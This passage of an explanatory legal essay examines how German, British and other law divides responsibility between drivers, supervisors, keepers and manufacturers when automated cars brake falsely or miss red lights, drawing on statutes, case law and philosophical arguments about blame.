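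If a Level 2 car doesn't stop for a red light, the driver must brake, whether or not the car gives a warning. The driver's duty is less clear when the car misidentifies the moon and slows down. No specific rule requires a driver to press the accelerator when the car slows unnecessarily, so only the general duty to drive with care applies. What that duty requires depends on who is behind and how sure the driver can be that the road is clear.

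### Germany's "obvious circumstances"

Germany has had rules for Level 3 since June 2017. Its Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), lets drivers turn away from the traffic and the controls as long as they stay alert enough to resume driving. They must take over without delay in two situations:

- when the system asks them to
- when they recognise, or obvious circumstances mean they must recognise, that the conditions for using the system as intended no longer hold

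The person who switches the system on still counts as the driver, even while the car is steering.

The second of these situations was disputed before the law passed. The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, complained that nobody could tell what was "obvious" without knowing how much attention drivers had to pay (Deutscher Bundestag, *Entwurf eines ... Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes*, 2017). If drivers had to monitor the car constantly, a missed road sign and the resulting speeding would be obvious. If they had to look up only now and then, sudden snowfall would be obvious. If they could turn away completely, nothing would be obvious until every warning light in the car was flashing. Parliament kept the word and added the requirement to stay alert, which rules out sleep but doesn't settle whether someone reading a report should have noticed a sign.

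"Intended use" is just as unclear, because it depends largely on how the manufacturer describes the system. In *Rechtssicher Fahren mit automatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2016), the consumer federation vzbv objected that the draft defined neither this term nor a "timely" takeover request. The Bundesrat worried that manufacturers could set the limits that would determine a driver's liability. For example, a manufacturer that excluded driving towards a low moon could make Nelson's problem the driver's responsibility. The transport ministry, however, reassured drivers that they could rely on the automated function if they used it properly, in a statement quoted in Verkehrsjurist's *Automatisierte Fahrfunktionen und die „bestimmungsgemäße Verwendung“ im Sinne des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes (StVG)* (2018).

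The law doesn't define "without delay" in seconds. The government interprets it as "without culpable hesitation", judged case by case. The Bundesrat had wanted the law to allow at least 1.5 to 2 seconds for human reactions, plus a safety margin. The average takeover time in experiments is 2.72 seconds, so the proposed minimum would have been too strict without a generous margin.

Under this test, a Level 3 driver has no clear duty to correct the moon error. The car has issued no request to take over, and it is still on the right kind of road in suitable weather. A driver who happens to look up may press the accelerator but probably doesn't have to.

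The red light is a harder case. Germany's approved Level 3 systems work only on motorways, where a red light usually means a closed tunnel or roadworks. If the driver sees one and the car isn't slowing, one could argue that the car has obviously left its intended use, because the Act requires a Level 3 system to be able to obey traffic rules. A defence lawyer could answer that the manual restricts use only by road, speed and weather, and that all three were within those limits.

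The Bundesrat noticed this gap, pointing out that a system may be unable to avert a danger alone even when it is being used as intended. It suggested requiring drivers to take over whenever necessary to avert a present danger. The Act, as amended in May 2026, still doesn't include this duty, so its takeover rule leaves open whether a driver who watches the car run the light must step in. That driver might still be negligent under general law.

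### Britain's user in charge

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* has clearer rules for the person who could drive but isn't driving, whom it calls the *user-in-charge*. While an authorised system is on, the user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the car drives. This protection ends if the car issues a transition demand, the Act's term for a takeover request, and the time allowed for responding runs out. It also doesn't cover someone who tampers with the car to use the system where it isn't authorised.

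The Act can also protect the user from blame for some offences that result from how the car drove before the user took over. Suppose a car drives too fast towards a red light and signals for the user to take over, and the user does so too late to stop. The user isn't guilty of running the light if the offence results from what the car did and the user then drove as well as a careful and competent driver could. But the user must prove that the system was in control at the relevant time.

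British law has no equivalent of "obvious circumstances". A user who watches the car approach a red light and does nothing is protected as long as the car has not issued a request to take over, but a user who brakes takes control and becomes responsible for what happens next. Similarly, if the car brakes for the moon, a user who presses the accelerator could lose that protection and become responsible as the driver. The rule is fair to users who have stopped watching, which the law allows, but it gives those who are watching little legal reason to correct the car.

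Responsibility for the driving passes to an *authorised self-driving entity*, usually the manufacturer. The law firm SHMA's guide, *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, explains that every authorised vehicle must have such an entity. Injured people can claim from the insurer under a 2018 act, according to Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability*.

None of this protects British drivers yet. The sections of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* on the user-in-charge did not take effect when it passed, and in June 2025 the Department for Transport said it planned to bring the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027. The protection will also apply only to vehicles that pass the Act's self-driving test, which excludes any car that, like Nelson's, needs someone to watch it and be ready to intervene.

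### When nobody is driving

At Level 4, German law gives some of the driver's duties to a *technical supervisor*, a person who can switch the car off or approve a manoeuvre from a distance but doesn't have to watch it constantly. If the car can continue only by breaking traffic law, it must bring itself to a safe stop and propose a way to continue. A car that mistook the moon for a red light would therefore stop, and might propose driving past the supposed light. The supervisor would have to assess the proposal and approve it if the data allowed a judgement and the manoeuvre was safe.

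If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger someone, the car must reject the order and move to a safe stop. Passengers can switch the system off at any time, which also makes the car stop safely, but they have no duty to do so. If the car fails to detect a real red light, it won't send the supervisor a request for help, and the supervisor has no specific duty to intervene.

| System | Moon taken for a red light | Real red light ignored |
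|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | Driver must use ordinary care, with no specific duty to accelerate | Driver must brake |
| Level 3, Germany | Probably no duty without a request | Duty open to dispute without a request |
| Level 3, Britain, once in force | No duty before a transition demand | No duty before a transition demand |
| Level 4, Germany | Supervisor must assess the car's proposal to continue | No duty for passengers, and none for the supervisor until the car signals a problem |

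### Fault when the car brakes for nothing

If a car brakes for nothing and another hits it from behind, courts usually look first at the driver behind. The Austrian administrative court VwGH (1991) held that drivers may rely on those behind them to keep a safe distance, and that the driver behind must allow for unexpected braking.

The Federal Supreme Court of Switzerland went further in *BGE 115 IV 248* (1989). It held that each driver is responsible only for the gap ahead, and that nobody can require the driver in front to speed up to widen the gap behind, because that would distract from the road ahead. The case long predates automatic braking, but its reasoning would help a driver who failed to cancel a false alarm, because pressing the accelerator to protect the car behind is close to what the court refused to require.

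The Vienna Convention also forbids the driver in front from braking abruptly unless safety requires it, and German traffic rules forbid hard braking without a compelling reason. A driver whose car brakes by itself hasn't chosen to violate either rule, but someone in Weedman's position has less of an excuse. If the car has braked for the same billboard several times, and the driver still approaches it on cruise control with a lorry close behind, a court could reasonably fault the driver for leaving the system on.

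The law tends to treat drivers more harshly for cancelling necessary braking than for failing to override a false alarm, partly because the car would have stopped if they had not intervened. Courts in many countries make some allowance for people who have to act in a sudden emergency, and a driver could point to a clear view or to earlier false alarms at the same spot. But on a dark road with nothing visible ahead, a careful driver would usually let the car brake. A driver worried about blame therefore has good reason to leave the brakes on.

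Compensation follows different rules from fines. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a survey by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), explains that a car's keeper, normally its owner, is liable for damage from its operation even if they did nothing wrong. A technical fault is generally no defence. German law also presumes that the driver was at fault unless the driver proves otherwise. After a false stop, the keeper of the front car may have to pay for part of the damage even though nobody in it made a mistake. In practice the insurer pays and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, but such claims often fail because software errors are hard to prove and insurers have limited access to the car's data.

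### Court decisions on false braking

At least one court has treated false braking as a defect in the car rather than a failing of the driver. In July 2022 Reuters, citing Der Spiegel, reported that a Munich court had ordered Tesla to refund most of the €112,000 a customer had paid for a Model X. An expert had found that the car didn't reliably recognise obstacles such as a narrowing at roadworks and sometimes braked unnecessarily. The judges considered this a serious hazard in city centres. Tesla argued that Autopilot wasn't meant for city traffic, but the court said drivers could not reasonably keep switching it on and off as their surroundings changed, because that would distract them.

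If switching a system off is too distracting to expect of drivers, repeatedly overriding it may be too. But the case was a dispute over a purchase, not a crash, and the ruling doesn't bind other courts.

Owners have had less success in the United States, where the jury in the Honda class action found for the company. In Australia, the law firm JGA Saddler brought a class action against Tesla in the Federal Court in 2025, partly over false braking. The case had not reached trial by late that year. Class actions like these are about whether buyers got the car they paid for, so even a win for the owners wouldn't decide whether a particular driver should have pressed the accelerator.

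### Whether a duty to intervene is fair

In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2015), the philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin asked whether users of self-driving cars should be required to watch the road and intervene. They thought this duty could make sense while people had a real chance of preventing accidents, but that blaming people who couldn't realistically do so would amount to punishing them for bad luck. The duty would also make the cars much less useful to people who can't drive. They suggested instead that users share responsibility for the risk they create by using such cars, and pay for it through a tax or compulsory insurance.

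Saying that a driver "can" intervene may mean that they have time to act or that they can stay attentive enough to do so. Nelson could certainly have pressed a pedal when the moon appeared. The driver in Anhui had between two and four seconds before the car hit a barrier, and probably couldn't have prevented the crash by then. Many cases fall in between, because a person can watch the road at any given moment but can't keep watching closely for hours while nothing happens. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's argument is clearly a reason to excuse drivers who had no time, but less clearly a reason to excuse those who had time but had stopped looking.

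In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator protects the technology and its makers by taking the blame, but may have had little real control. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France Flight 447. The Tempe crash partly fits this pattern. Arizona prosecuted the operator and not Uber, but an attentive operator would probably have had time to act.

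False braking can also shift blame to someone outside the car. If a car brakes for a billboard and a lorry hits the car from behind, the lorry driver is usually presumed to be at fault, despite not having chosen the software, seen a warning on its screen or been able to override it. This presumption makes sense when the driver in front brakes for a child, but less so when a known software fault causes the braking, because the manufacturer may never hear about the crash.

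The main reply to both arguments is that drivers choose to use these systems and know the limits. Tesla warns owners that its traffic-light feature may stop for lights that don't exist. The sleeping driver in Bavaria had deliberately defeated his car's safeguards, so it is hard to see him as a victim of the design. Anyone who can't watch the road for hours can switch the system off and drive manually.

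This is a good reply for cruise control, but it is much weaker for emergency braking, which comes on automatically and, under the US standard, can't have a dedicated off switch. It also can't justify the braking to the driver behind, who never agreed to the system's use.

Warnings also do not always tell drivers what they most need to know. The name "Full Self-Driving" suggests the opposite of what the package's manual says, and in December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's marketing of its driver assistance had misled consumers. Britain's new law will restrict how companies market both automated and other vehicles, according to *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a guide by the law firm CMS. But better names would solve only part of the problem, because a driver who understands that the car needs supervision may still lose focus after half an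 hour.

It therefore seems fairest to divide the blame according to what each party could have done. The Benavides jury did so when it assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and the rest to the driver.

### What manufacturers accept in return for control

If a driver is allowed to look away, someone else has to take responsibility for the driving, and some manufacturers have offered to. In 2015 Volvo's chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, said the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode, though it had no such car on sale. Mercedes-Benz made a similar commitment for an actual product, its Level 3 system Drive Pilot. The magazine Road & Track reported in March 2022 that the company would take responsibility for the car's operation while the system was engaged.

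A company's promise to pay for damage gives the driver only limited protection. The company can't exempt the driver from traffic law, and the driver still has to take over when asked. In Germany, the vehicle keeper's insurer would normally pay an injured person first, regardless of the promise.

Mercedes also limited its risk by restricting where Drive Pilot worked. In Germany, it could drive at up to 95 km/h in the right-hand lane of a motorway when following another vehicle. BMW's Level 3 system worked only up to 60 km/h.

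In early 2026 both companies announced they were dropping Level 3. Mercedes left it out of the updated S-Class, at least for now, and BMW removed it from the 7 Series. The parliamentary research service gives high costs and low demand as the reasons. According to press reports it cites, Mercedes is concentrating on an advanced Level 2 system for city streets and country roads. That system can drive in many more places than Drive Pilot could, but the driver is responsible the whole time.

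Manufacturers may have to accept more liability even if they don't volunteer to. In 2017 the Bundesrat proposed making them strictly liable in proportion to how much of the driving their systems did, but Germany kept the keeper's liability instead. New European Union rules, which member states must adopt by 9 December 2026, explicitly treat software as a product and make a defect easier to prove when technical complexity would otherwise make this excessively difficult. The rules apply only to products that reach the market after that date, so the owner of an older car that brakes for a misidentified object will still have to rely on the old rules.
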